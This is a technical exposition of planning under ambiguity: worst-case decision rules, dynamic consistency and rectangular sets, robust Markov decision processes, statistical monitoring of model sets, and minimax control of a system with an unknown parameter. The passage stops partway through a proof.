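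The agent loses the evidence because it conditions each model separately. Within the model "the deck is deck 1", the deck is certain to be deck 1 before and after the draws. The draws only affect how plausible the two models are relative to each other, and K does not record that. A Bayesian records it in the posterior. The majority policy uses it too, because its score with deck 2 is an average over all sequences of 83 cards, and few of those have a majority of type 1.

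If the agent is allowed to keep drawing cards, it can postpone its guess forever. After 83 draws, guessing now guarantees a 1/2 chance of winning, while drawing another 83 cards and guessing the majority type among them guarantees more than 99%. So the agent draws again, and then faces the same choice. An agent that never guesses loses the game, so it can keep adopting plans that each guarantee a 99% chance of winning and still have no chance of winning.

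### Before or after the signal

Grünwald and Halpern explain the disagreement by distinguishing two games against an opponent they call the bookie. In the early-choice game, the bookie picks a distribution from the set, and then both players see a value of X drawn from it. In the late-choice game, both players see X first, and the bookie then picks any distribution in the set that makes this value possible. In both games, the agent then acts, and Y is drawn from the chosen distribution given X.

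They prove that the rule fixed in advance is the best play in the early-choice game, and that conditioning every distribution before applying the worst-case rule is best in the late-choice game. They see no real inconsistency, because an agent that knows which game it is playing has no reason to change its mind. In the late-choice game, the chance to see X can leave the agent worse off, because the bookie also sees X and may benefit more from it. In Walley's example, the bookie would make the second toss certain to land tails, whatever the first showed.

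As Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge, most agents have no bookie to deal with and know only that some distribution in the set is true. Even so, the early-choice game clearly applies to the card game, because the dealer chose the deck before the first draw. An agent that tosses a coin after 83 draws is protecting itself against a dealer who swaps the deck after looking at the cards.

### Rectangular sets

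The two games have the same solution if the set is so large that choosing late gives the bookie no new options. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, which a journal published in 2003, call such sets rectangular. For a single observation x followed by an outcome y, take any distribution P in the set and, for each x, any distribution Qₓ in the set. Paste them together as follows:

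R(x, y) = P(x) Qₓ(y | x)

The set is rectangular if it contains every R made this way. If P and all the Qₓ are the same distribution, R is that distribution too. The condition therefore adds a requirement only when R combines one model's probabilities for the observations with other models' predictions after them.

The set of two decks is not rectangular. The table shows a pasted model for the game with one draw. In this model, the card is drawn with the probabilities of deck 1, and the true deck is then deck 2 if the card is of type 1 and deck 1 if it is of type 2.

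| Model | Probability of drawing type 1 | True deck after type 1 | True deck after type 2 | Success of guessing the type drawn | Success of a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deck 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Deck 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Pasted | 2/3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Pasting the two models together in every possible way produces eight models. The best guarantee against all eight is 1/2, so an agent that plans with the enlarged set intends from the beginning to toss a coin. It never changes its plan, but it also gains nothing from the card.

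Epstein and Schneider proved a theorem about when a worst-case agent is consistent over time. The agent ranks plans at every point in a tree of possible events. At each point, the ranking satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions and depends only on what can still happen. The agent considers every event in the tree possible and ranks lotteries with known odds the same way at all times. It is also dynamically consistent, meaning that if two plans give the same result now, and the agent will prefer the first at the next step whatever it learns, it already prefers the first now. All these conditions hold exactly when the agent has a closed, convex and rectangular set of distributions that each give every event a positive probability, updates each distribution by conditioning on what it learns, and ranks plans by their worst-case expected utility over the set.

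Such an agent can plan backwards from the end. The value of a plan h at time t is

V_t(h) = min_m E_m[u(h_t) + β V_{t+1}(h)]

where h_t is what the plan yields at time t, u is the agent's utility function, β is a discount factor, and m ranges over the distributions that the agent considers possible for the next step alone. Robust MDPs need rectangular sets for the same reason, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* explains. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, derive a similar condition for agents whose attitude to uncertainty is not a minimum over a set of distributions, and use it to design an experimental test of dynamic consistency.

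Rectangularity is sufficient for consistency in a given decision, but not necessary. In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, X is a fair coin toss unrelated to Y or to the true model. The set is not rectangular, but replanning after observing X does no harm.

### What enlarging the set costs

Adding all the pasted distributions makes any set rectangular. In the worthless-signal example, the enlarged set contains every distribution of X and Y, so the agent gives up the one thing it knew, that Y = 1 has probability 2/3.

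Epstein and Schneider show a similar loss with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. Suppose the agent puts the probability of blue somewhere between 1/6 and 1/2. Someone draws a ball and will first tell the agent only whether it is green. The agent compares two bets of $1:

| Bet wins on | Worst case before the news | Worst case if the ball is not green | Worst case before the news, enlarged set |
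|---|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/9 |

At first the agent prefers a bet on blue or green to a bet on red or green, because it knows that exactly two thirds of the balls are blue or green. If it learns that the ball is not green, it switches to the bet on red or green, which now wins only if the ball is red. Both bets win if the ball is green, so this switch violates dynamic consistency. The enlarged set removes the violation by reversing the first preference, but it also allows the probability of red to be anything from 1/5 to 5/9, although the agent knows that a third of the balls are red.

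Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the agent will learn and when. If the agent were going to learn whether the ball is red, instead of whether it is green, the original set would already be rectangular. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) warns that the word "rectangular" can mislead for this reason.

Epstein and Schneider conclude that dynamic consistency may be too strong a requirement in examples like the urn. Elsewhere, they defend the enlargement by separating the models that an agent considers possible from the set it uses to rank plans. The second set also reflects how the agent reasons, including its use of backward planning. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, axiomatize this idea. Their agent starts from objective information and adds exactly the distributions it needs for consistency. The enlarged set makes sense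 as a description of preferences, but it is a poor basis for planning in the card game, where the agent would give up a 2/3 chance of winning to guard against a pasted deck that it knows doesn't exist.

### Why almost-sure success escapes the problem

Suppose a policy succeeds with probability 1 in every candidate model, and a history has positive probability p in model i when the agent follows this policy. If the policy failed in model i with probability f after this history, its overall probability of failure in that model would be at least p × f. The overall probability is zero, so f must be zero. The rest of the policy therefore still succeeds with probability 1 in every model that remains in K.

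When an agent replans against K, its old plan therefore still has a perfect guarantee. Chatterjee and colleagues' recursion relies on this when it treats what follows a revealing transition as a new problem with fewer models. The agent still needs to stick with its plan when others are equally good. In the game with the missing card, an agent that has seen 51 different cards can name the missing card now, or draw once more and then name it. Both plans succeed with probability 1, so an agent that chooses afresh each time could keep drawing forever.

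The argument no longer holds once some failure is allowed. If a policy fails with probability at most 1% in model i, its failure probability after a history of probability p can be as high as 0.01/p, or 1 if that is smaller. With deck 2, a majority of type 1 after 83 draws is so rare that the majority policy can fail every time it happens and still keep its 99% guarantee.

### Does this discredit the worst-case rule?

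Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, dispute the view that Ellsberg's choices are rational responses to unknown odds. The paper appeared in a journal in 2009 as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They use a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after seeing it analysed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that people would be embarrassed by Ellsberg's choices if they saw where these lead over time, and they consider three ways an agent could deal with its own changes of mind.

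A naive agent does not foresee them. It may make a plan, abandon it halfway, and end up with less in every possible state than another available plan would have given it.

A sophisticated agent foresees that it will change its mind and may refuse free information to prevent this. In the worthless-signal example, suppose a correct prediction wins $60. The agent expects $40 if it never sees X and $30 if it does, so it would pay up to $10 to avoid looking. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who preferred not to look at available data should be embarrassed.

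The third agent keeps to its plan by discarding distributions that would make it change its mind. Its choices can then depend on money it has already spent. Suppose an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent can first pay S dollars for a ticket that wins $10 if a ball drawn from the urn is yellow. It then learns whether the ball is yellow, and if not, bets on black or red to win $10. If it buys the ticket, its best plan is to bet on red, which guarantees an expected 20/3 − S dollars. If it doesn't, its best plan is to bet on black, which guarantees an expected 10/3 dollars. The agent therefore buys the ticket and bets on red if S is $3, but declines and bets on black if S is $4. Once it learns that the ball is not yellow, it faces the same choice between black and red in both cases, except for the money already spent.

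In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Siniscalchi (2009) replies that these are trade-offs rather than absurdities. A theory can have any two of three things: complete freedom in how agents respond to unknown odds, choices that depend only on what can still happen, and dynamic consistency. He says that the choice of which one to give up is a matter of taste, as is Al-Najjar and Weinstein's embarrassment. He agrees with them that naive planning is irrational, because it can leave the agent worse off in every state.

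Siniscalchi's main argument is that an agent refuses to look at X because it cannot otherwise stop its later self from abandoning its plan, not because it is averse to information. If the agent could commit itself to any plan, information would never hurt it, because it could always commit to a plan that ignores the information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated this appeal to commitment. They answer that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is fighting a physical urge, whereas an agent that fears its own later reasoning could reason differently. Siniscalchi replies that the agent has already reconsidered its preferences and still has them.

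Siniscalchi's point about commitment is especially strong for planning. A planner who can commit to a policy doesn't need to worry that a later self will abandon it, and the early-choice game shows that the policy is right for a world that was fixed beforehand. The objection does apply to agents that replan as they go. The objection also shows that an action may be part of the best policy even though the models still in K don't justify it.

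### Three remedies compared

The agent can commit to a policy in advance, drop models that have become too unlikely, or enlarge its set of models until the set is rectangular. The table gives the probability of a correct answer that each remedy guarantees in two of the examples. The threshold agent, which uses the second remedy, drops a model when the observations are less than 1/100 as likely under that model as under the model that fits them best.

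| Method | Worthless signal | Two-type deck, 15 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Replan against the whole consistent set | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Commit in advance | 0.667 | 0.912 |
| Drop unlikely models, then replan | 0.500 | 0.701 |
| Plan with the rectangular set | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Commitment has the best guarantee by definition, but the agent may have to work out what to do after every possible history. Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that a Bayesian can wait and plan only for the history that occurs, which may take exponentially less work.

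A least favourable prior can provide the same shortcut. Grünwald and Halpern show that the rule fixed in advance is always a best response to a single distribution, which is in the set if the set is convex. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) proposes updating such a prior as data arrive. In the card game, the prior gives each deck a probability of 1/2, and after 60 cards of type 1 and 23 of type 2, the updated prior favours deck 1 by 137 billion to one. In the worthless-signal example, the prior makes X and Y independent, so the agent keeps predicting 1. However, the prior depends on the stakes, and it may leave ties, as with the decks of five and four cards.

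With the updated prior, one can also check whether a rule still looks sensible after the data are in. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* finds that minimax-regret rules, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein left out of their critique, can fail this check in realistic problems of choosing treatments and combining evidence.

A policy fixed in advance may also choose a worse action than necessary after an observation that rules out the worst model. In one of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, X = 1 is impossible in model 2, where every rule errs with probability 2/3. If the agent sees X = 1, it knows that model 1 is true and can choose between an action that errs with probability 1/2 and one that errs with probability 3/5. Both choices leave the worst case at 2/3, so the minimax criterion allows either. The planner has to require that the policy also do as well as possible in branches that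 are impossible under the worst model. Infra-Bayesian agents instead keep track of the value of branches that did not occur.

Dropping unlikely models is a compromise for agents that want to learn from data without a prior. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, consider the Bayesian model of learning extreme, because it assumes agents are implausibly ambitious about what they can learn in complicated environments. With a threshold of 1/100, an agent in the card game drops a deck when the other type leads by seven cards, since 2⁷ = 128 is the first power of 2 above 100. If the agent keeps drawing until it drops a deck, it takes about 21 draws on average and drops the true deck with probability 1/129. With n models and a threshold of α, the probability of ever dropping the true one is at most (n − 1)α.

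The threshold also stops the agent from postponing forever, because eventually only one deck is left. But if the agent has to guess early, the lead is often too small to rule out the other deck, and it tosses a coin even though the cards favour one deck, so it wins only 70% of the time after 15 draws. The threshold hardly helps with the worthless signal, because a single observation rarely makes a model very unlikely. To keep predicting 1 after seeing that signal, the agent would have to drop every distribution under which the observed value of X is less than about two thirds as likely as under the best one.

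The rectangular set does badly in both examples because each involves a single fixed distribution. It suits a world in which the probabilities can change at every step. Epstein and Schneider describe a random walk in which a number goes up or down by 1 at each step. Suppose the probability of going up can change from step to step but always lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Every pasted combination is then possible, so the set is rectangular from the start, and an agent loses nothing by replanning after each step.

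## Transition probabilities known only within bounds

In a robust Markov decision process (MDP), the planner has a set P(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state for each state s and action a, rather than a list of complete models. The true distribution can be a different member of the set at every step. A random walk whose chance of going up stays between 0.4 and 0.6 is a small example. The idea dates back to at least 1973, and Garud Iyengar and, independently, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui developed its modern form in 2005. The 2024 survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes two common kinds of set. An interval MDP gives every transition probability a lower and an upper bound. An L₁-MDP limits the sum of the absolute differences between the possible probabilities and their estimates.

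### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow. The robust Bellman equation replaces this average with the lowest one that nature can arrange:

V(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ min_{p ∈ P(s, a)} Σ_{s′} p(s′) V(s′) ]

Here r is the reward and γ is a discount factor below 1. If the aim is only to reach a goal, the planner drops r and γ and sets V to 1 at the goal and 0 at dead ends. Value iteration starts with a rough guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly.

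Suppose a robot has to reach a dock. From the start it can take a shortcut, or a corridor that leads to a hall. It may get stuck anywhere, and then it fails.

| State and action | Dock | Hall | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, shortcut | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.05 to 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.45 |
| Start, corridor | 0 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Hall, drive on | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

In the first round, only the dock has value 1. Nature makes the dock as unlikely as the bounds allow, so the shortcut scores 0.3, the corridor 0, and the hall 0.7.

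In the second round, the hall is worth 0.7 and nature assigns probabilities to the shortcut's three outcomes. In the survey's simple method, each outcome first gets its lower bound, which uses 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.4 of the probability. Nature then assigns the remaining 0.6, starting with the worst outcome. "Stuck" rises to its upper bound of 0.45, the hall gets the last 0.2 and ends at 0.25, and the dock stays at 0.3. The shortcut therefore scores 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.475. The corridor scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so it is now the better action, and a third round changes nothing.

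A planner that used the midpoint of every interval would choose the shortcut, which would succeed with probability 0.70, compared with 0.68 for the corridor. The robust planner chooses the corridor, which lowers the probability of success by 0.02 if the midpoints are right and raises it by 0.085 in the worst case.

The equation assumes that nature sees the agent's action before it picks a distribution. In an example from the survey, action a has an expected reward of 100 − 50x and action b has an expected reward of 50 + 50x, where x is the same unknown number between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action, it picks x = 0.9 for a and x = 0.1 for b, so the agent expects 55 either way. If nature has to pick x first, the agent can toss a fair coin to choose an action and expect 75 whatever x is. A set is s-rectangular if nature's choices in different states are independent but its choices for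 the actions within a state may be linked, as here. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, like the robot's, nature also chooses independently for each action.

### A fixed world and a changing one

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes a passage in which Iyengar says that the transition probabilities are fixed but the planner can only estimate them to within a set. Iyengar regarded the best policy against a fixed choice of probabilities as NP-hard to compute, and therefore let nature choose new ones at every step. The resulting value is a lower bound on what the agent can guarantee when the probabilities are fixed.

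A set of 2026 lecture notes, also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that this lower bound is exact for (s, a)-rectangular sets. In the robot's problem, one fixed model has every probability at the value nature chose in the second round. No policy succeeds in that model with a probability above 0.56, however much history it uses, and the corridor guarantees 0.56.

The bound can be far too low if the original models tie the states together. Suppose a task has two steps, which take place in different states, and both must succeed. There are two candidate models:

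| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Worst recombination | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Best recombination | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

If one model holds throughout, the agent succeeds with probability 0.45, whichever model it is. If nature can use model B for the first step and model A for the second, the guarantee falls to 0.25. A planner who records only that each step succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9 also gets 0.25, because the intervals don't show that one step is easy when the other is hard.

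This can change the decision. If another plan succeeds with a known probability of 0.4, a planner who allows recombination prefers it, and does worse in both of the listed models. The relative gap also grows with the length of the task. With ten steps that alternate between the two kinds, the guaranteed probability of success is about 1.8% under the fixed models and about 0.1% under recombination. The lower figure is right only if unrelated causes determine how hard each step is.

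Past frequencies are also useless when nature can choose any distribution in P(s, a) each time, whatever happened before. Suppose the robot has driven on from the hall 1,000 times and reached the dock 900 times. If the success probability were fixed, 0.7 would hardly be credible, because by Hoeffding's inequality it would produce that many successes with probability at most exp(−80). But nature may still pick 0.7 for the next drive, so the agent knows no more about that drive than it knew from the bounds at the start. Raskin calls robust MDPs and families of fixed models formally incomparable for this reason.

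An example in the lecture notes quantifies this. At every second step, the agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, and the agent then returns to the choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always chose correctly would collect 4.74 in total.

If the correct action never changes, the agent can choose its first action by coin toss, see which state it reaches, and choose correctly from then on. This guarantees 4.29. If nature can swap the actions before each choice, the best policy is to toss a coin every time, which guarantees 2.37. The policy that learns from its first try would then guarantee only 0.45, because nature could swap the actions as soon as the agent had settled on one.

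The guarantee can also drop to 2.37 in a fixed world. Suppose the first action leads to the good state with fixed probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. At p = 1/2 both actions are equally good, there is nothing to learn, and every policy collects 2.37. The worst-case rule therefore ranks choosing by coin toss forever equal to learning from the first try, even though learning does better for every other p. Solving the robust Bellman equation gives the coin-toss policy. So a policy computed from a robust MDP may ignore useful evidence even when the world is fixed and the computed guarantee is correct.

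### Why computation favours rectangular sets

With a rectangular set, nature's problem splits into many small problems that can be solved separately. In the robot's problem, nature could find its worst choice for the shortcut without considering its choice in the hall. If the set is not rectangular, solving the problems separately can give the wrong answer. In the two-step task, the robust Bellman equation takes 0.5 for the first step from model B and 0.5 for the second from model A. It returns 0.25 instead of the correct 0.45, because neither model is worst in both states.

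Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem worked out in 2013 how much depends on this. The survey summarises their results for a fixed model and discounted rewards. For convex sets they are:

| Nature's choices | Kind of policy that is sufficient | Computing a policy's worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each state and action | Deterministic, no memory | Polynomial time |
| Independent for each state | Randomised, no memory | Polynomial time |
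| Linked between states | Randomised, with memory | NP-hard |

For sets that are not convex, computing a policy's worst case is NP-hard in general in all three rows.

The problem in the last row is NP-hard even when the agent has nothing to decide. The lecture notes prove this, following Joel Goh and coauthors, with a traveller who moves at random along one-way roads between n towns and earns 1 whenever it is in its home town. Nature picks the probabilities, but those of entering any given town must add up to 1, which links the choices at all the towns. This constraint also means that the traveller takes at most n steps on average to return home. Because later rewards count for less, irregular return times would only help the traveller, so the worst case is a return after exactly n steps every time. Nature can arrange this only if some route visits every town once and then returns. Computing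 the worst case would therefore show whether such a route exists, and deciding that is a standard NP-complete problem.

According to the notes, finding the policy with the best guarantee is NP-hard even for two fixed models. This is consistent with the polynomial-time results for two models because those concern almost-sure success, while here the planner has to compare expected rewards.

*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) shows that rectangular sets are the only ones for which a robust Bellman equation gives the right answer in general. Some other sets work if the rewards satisfy extra conditions, but the paper also shows that each of these has a rectangular equivalent that gives every policy the same worst case, so they provide no new assessment of any policy. A planner who wants the 0.45 has to replace the equation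 with a method that tracks the history.

### Sets built from data

The bounds often come from repeated trials. If an outcome occurred in a certain share of N independent trials, Hoeffding's inequality says that this share differs from the true probability by more than w with probability at most δ, where

w = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

The robot's problem needs five intervals: three for the shortcut and one each for the corridor and the hall, which have only two outcomes, so one probability determines the other. If each interval has a 1% chance of missing the true probability, all five contain the true values with probability at least 95%. At that error rate, the widths in the robot's table correspond to 67 trials of the shortcut, 1,060 of the corridor and 265 of driving on from the hall.

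The planner can now say with 95% confidence that the corridor policy reaches the dock with probability at least 0.56. The lecture notes give the general rule that a policy does at least as well as its computed worst case with at least the probability that the set contains the true model. The 95% is how often the whole procedure succeeds when planners repeat it with fresh data. It is not the probability that this particular set contains the true model, which would require a prior.

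The actual confidence is usually higher. The corridor policy never uses the shortcut's three intervals, and overestimating the corridor does no harm if the hall is better than its lower bound. Planning against the rectangular set leaves out this compensation because it treats every estimate as wrong in the harmful direction at once.

More data make the intervals narrower, so a planner that recomputes them can learn even though no single plan does. If the shortcut's estimates and the corridor's and hall's intervals stay the same, the shortcut guarantees 0.675 − w. This exceeds 0.56 once w is below 0.115, which takes 201 trials. A planner that recomputes its policy after the 201st trial switches to the shortcut.

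But a robot that follows the robust policy takes the corridor, so it never gets beyond 67 trials of the shortcut. The robust Bellman equation treats the current set as final, so it assigns no value to narrowing the set by trying the shortcut again. The survey also describes optimistic planning, which assumes the most favorable probabilities in the set. Under that assumption, the shortcut scores 0.925 and the corridor 0.81, so an optimistic robot would explore the shortcut, at the risk of getting stuck.

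Recomputation also relies on conflicting assumptions. Hoeffding's inequality needs trials with the same success probability, while the plan allows that probability to change at every step. This combination is cautious if the probability is fixed, but if it drifts, the narrow intervals may describe conditions that no longer hold. If a planner computes a new 95% set every day, the chance that at least one set excludes the true probabilities is well above 5%, unless the planner divides the 5% among all the days.

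### Planning only for the current state

Value iteration updates every state in each round, which is impossible in very large problems. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) presents robust sparse sampling, an algorithm that plans only for the agent's current state. It uses a simulator built from the estimated probabilities to draw C possible next states for each action, then repeats this from each sampled state to a depth of H steps. It then works backwards from the last layer to find the best first action.

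Ordinary sparse sampling estimates an action's value as the average of its C samples. The robust version assumes that up to a share ρ of the probability may belong to different outcomes than the simulator suggests, and that a failure state worth 0 exists. In the worst case, this share moves from the best outcomes to the failure state. Suppose eight of ten samples are worth 0.9, two are worth 0.4, and ρ is 0.2. The ordinary average is 0.80. The robust calculation replaces two of the best samples with zeros and gets 0.62.

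The first test was FrozenLake, in which an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid of slippery cells without falling into a hole. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.4 and otherwise slips to one side. Next to holes, the simulator overstated the 0.4 by ρ. Both algorithms looked three steps ahead with 50 samples per action. The table gives average discounted returns over 1,000 runs, with standard errors of about 0.01:

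| Error ρ next to holes | Robust sparse sampling | Ordinary sparse sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.177 | 0.172 |
| 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.123 |
| 0.4 | 0.126 | 0.098 |
| 0.6 | 0.118 | 0.080 |

Ordinary sparse sampling with a correct simulator scored 0.249. The difference at ρ = 0.1 was within the noise, but the robust version was clearly better for larger errors.

In the second test, the agent balanced a pole on a cart, and the simulator understated the random disturbances in a narrow zone of the track. The robust version did worse than the ordinary one when the real disturbances were mild and better when they were strong. Its returns hardly changed as the disturbances grew.

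These tests favor the robust version because it was given the states that the simulator modeled incorrectly. In FrozenLake it was also given the exact size of the error, so the true probabilities lay on the edge of its set. Shazman and colleagues acknowledge that ρ is often hard to estimate in practice.

They also prove that the algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best robust policy, however many states there are. The proof doesn't cover the experiments, so the case for the method rests on their results. With a discount factor of 0.99, four actions and ρ = 0.2, an error of at most 1 requires about 21 billion samples per action and a depth of 110 steps. An error of 1 is four times the best return in FrozenLake. At a depth of three, the last layer of the lookahead has 8 million states, and each further step multiplies this by 200.

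### Detecting that the whole set is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the true probabilities lie within the bounds. Observations rarely contradict this, since almost any sequence of outcomes is possible under some choice of probabilities within the bounds. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole set statistically while the agent is running. Its monitors raise a false alarm with probability at most α (here 5%) over a run of any length.

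The monitor works like a gambler who bets against the set. It starts with a wealth of 1. Before each step it announces a payoff e(s′) for every possible next state s′, and afterwards it multiplies its wealth by the payoff for the state that occurred. The bet is fair if

Σ_{s′} p(s′) e(s′) ≤ 1 for every p in P(s, a)

If the true transition probabilities are always in the set, the gambler cannot expect to gain at any step, even if those probabilities keep changing. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 5%, the monitor raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 20.

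In the main example, an agent moves left or right along a line. In the model, each move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the agent goes the other way. In reality, a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55.

Suppose the agent keeps moving right. A bet that pays 1.1 for success and 0.4 for a slip is fair, because its highest expected payoff under the model is 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. In the real wind, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

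0.95 ln 1.1 + 0.05 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045

per step, so the wealth reaches 20 after about 67 steps. A bet that pays 1/0.85 for success and nothing for a slip is also fair, and has a higher expected payoff in the wind, but the first slip ruins the gambler.

If a planner widens the bounds to be safe but they are still too narrow, the error takes longer to detect. With the best possible bet, detection would take about 59 steps if the model allowed success probabilities up to 0.85, and about 179 if it allowed them up to 0.9.

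In practice, a monitor starts without information about the wind and has to learn how to bet. In a test with 13 cells and an agent that moved left nine times out of ten, a monitor given the true probabilities took about 130 steps. One that learned a separate bet for every transition took about 2,100, because it had to learn the wind's effect again in every cell. A third, which used only the probability the model had assigned to each outcome, took about 1,200. This third monitor could not detect the wind if the agent moved left and right equally often, because the success rates of 0.95 and 0.55 would average 0.75, the rate the model predicts.

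Kurečka and colleagues propose a monitor that runs 300 gamblers with different betting rules in parallel and averages their wealth. Each rule can use any feature of the history. When the rules used the agent's position, which pooled evidence from all the cells, the monitor took about 350 steps.

They compared the monitors in 925 cases based on 23 environments, with 300 runs of up to 10,000 steps in each case. In the 148 cases where the model was correct or its bounds contained the true probabilities, every monitor's false alarm rate stayed below 5%. They measured missed errors on the 210,221 runs in which a monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. Without information about position, the new monitor missed 5.0% of these, compared with 15.8% for the monitor that used only the predicted probabilities and 21.5% for the one that learned each transition separately. In the grid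 problems, adding the position nearly doubled the number of errors the new monitor found, so its advantage depends partly on someone guessing which features matter.

Even a good monitor can only test the transitions that the agent makes. If the robot always takes the corridor, the shortcut's true probabilities could lie far outside their intervals without the monitor ever raising an alarm.

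## Controlling an unstable system with an unknown parameter

In a robust MDP, nature can choose new transition probabilities at every step. Control engineers often face an unknown that stays fixed, such as the mass of a load, and the controller has to learn about it while keeping the system within safe limits. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, gives an exact solution to one of the simplest problems of this kind. The state x is a single number that should stay near 0, and it changes as follows:

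x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The state x(t) starts at 0. At each step the controller observes x(t) and chooses the input u(t). The disturbance w(t) can be anything from −1 to 1. The factor a is fixed but known only to lie between −D and D, so every number in that range is a candidate model. The controller's score is its peak, the largest distance from 0 that the state reaches in the worst case over a and all the disturbances.

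If a is above 1 or below −1, the system is unstable, and any deviation grows at each step unless the controller counteracts it. A controller that knew a could choose u(t) = −a x(t). The next state would then equal w(t), so the peak would be 1. No controller can guarantee less, because a disturbance of size 1 can always push the state away from 0.

### Why no fixed linear rule works

The simplest controllers choose u(t) = −k x(t) with a fixed number k. The state then follows

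x(t+1) = (a − k) x(t) + w(t)

and stays bounded under all disturbances only if a − k lies strictly between −1 and 1. A given k therefore works only for values of a less than 1 away from it. If D is at least 1, no k is that close to both −D and D.

With D = 3, suppose k = 0, a = 3 and every disturbance is 1. The state goes 0, 1, 4, 13, 40, 121. Setting k = 3 would completely cancel this growth, but if a were −3, it would make the state grow in magnitude about sixfold at every step. So the controller has to use the history to learn more about a.

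### What each observation reveals

After each step, the controller knows everything in the equation except a and w(t). Since w(t) lies between −1 and 1, the product a x(t) must be within 1 of x(t+1) − u(t). Dividing by x(t) confines a to a window of width 2/|x(t)|, centred on

(x(t+1) − u(t)) / x(t)

The controller keeps the part of its old interval that lies inside the window. Engineers call this set-membership identification and have studied it since at least 1982. Because the disturbances have a known limit, an observation can rule out models with certainty, as in the game with the missing card.

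The window narrows as the state moves away from 0, so the controller learns most about the parameter when it is controlling the system poorly. The window is 20 wide at a state of 0.1 and 0.5 wide at a state of 4, and at 0 the observation gives no information.

Ho's controller acts as if a were the midpoint of the surviving interval. Suppose D = 3, a = 3 and the first two disturbances are both 1. The first disturbance moves the state from 0 to 1 and gives no information about a, so the midpoint stays at 0 and the controller again applies no input. The state then moves to 3 × 1 + 1 = 4. The window of values of a consistent with this move runs from 3 to 5 and overlaps the old interval only at 3. This identifies a exactly, and from then on the controller keeps the state between −1 and 1.

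If a is 2 and the second disturbance is 0.5, the controller needs longer:

| Step | State | Surviving interval | Midpoint | Input | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 to 3 | 2.25 | −5.625 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.625 | 1.5 to 2 | 1.75 | 2.844 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.406 | 2 only | 2 | 2.813 | any |

At steps 2 and 3, the disturbance pushes the state as far from 0 as it can, and this is what reveals a.

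Smaller disturbances can prevent the controller from learning more about a. If a = 1, the first disturbance is 0.25 and all later ones are 0, the state stays at 0.25 forever. The window always runs from −3 to 5, so the interval never shrinks. This does not worsen the peak.

### The least guaranteed peak

Ho proves that, for every D above 0, the lowest peak any controller can guarantee is 1 + D, and that the midpoint controller achieves it. With D = 3, this peak is 4, as in the first example. If a were known, a controller could guarantee a peak of 1, so not knowing a raises the lowest guaranteed peak by D.

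To see that no controller can do better, let nature push by 1 in the direction of the first input u(0), or in either direction if u(0) = 0. The state x(1) then has size at least 1. Because the state started at 0, a had no influence on this step, so the next input u(1) is the same for every a. Nature picks D or −D as the value of a, whichever makes a x(1) point in the same direction as u(1), and adds a disturbance of 1 in that direction. The result is

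|x(2)| = D |x(1)| + |u(1)| + 1 ≥ D + 1

Nature can choose *a* at the start, even though it seems to choose late here, because it can work out a deterministic controller's inputs in advance. Randomising doesn't help the controller the way the fair coin did in the a/b example. Ho shows that nature can force an expected peak of at least 1 + D even if it has to fix *a* and all the disturbances before the controller randomises.

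The other half of the proof shows that the midpoint controller never exceeds 1 + D. Write L(t) for the length of the surviving interval. The midpoint is at most L(t)/2 away from the true a, so

|x(t+1)| ≤ L(t) |x(t)| / 2 + 1

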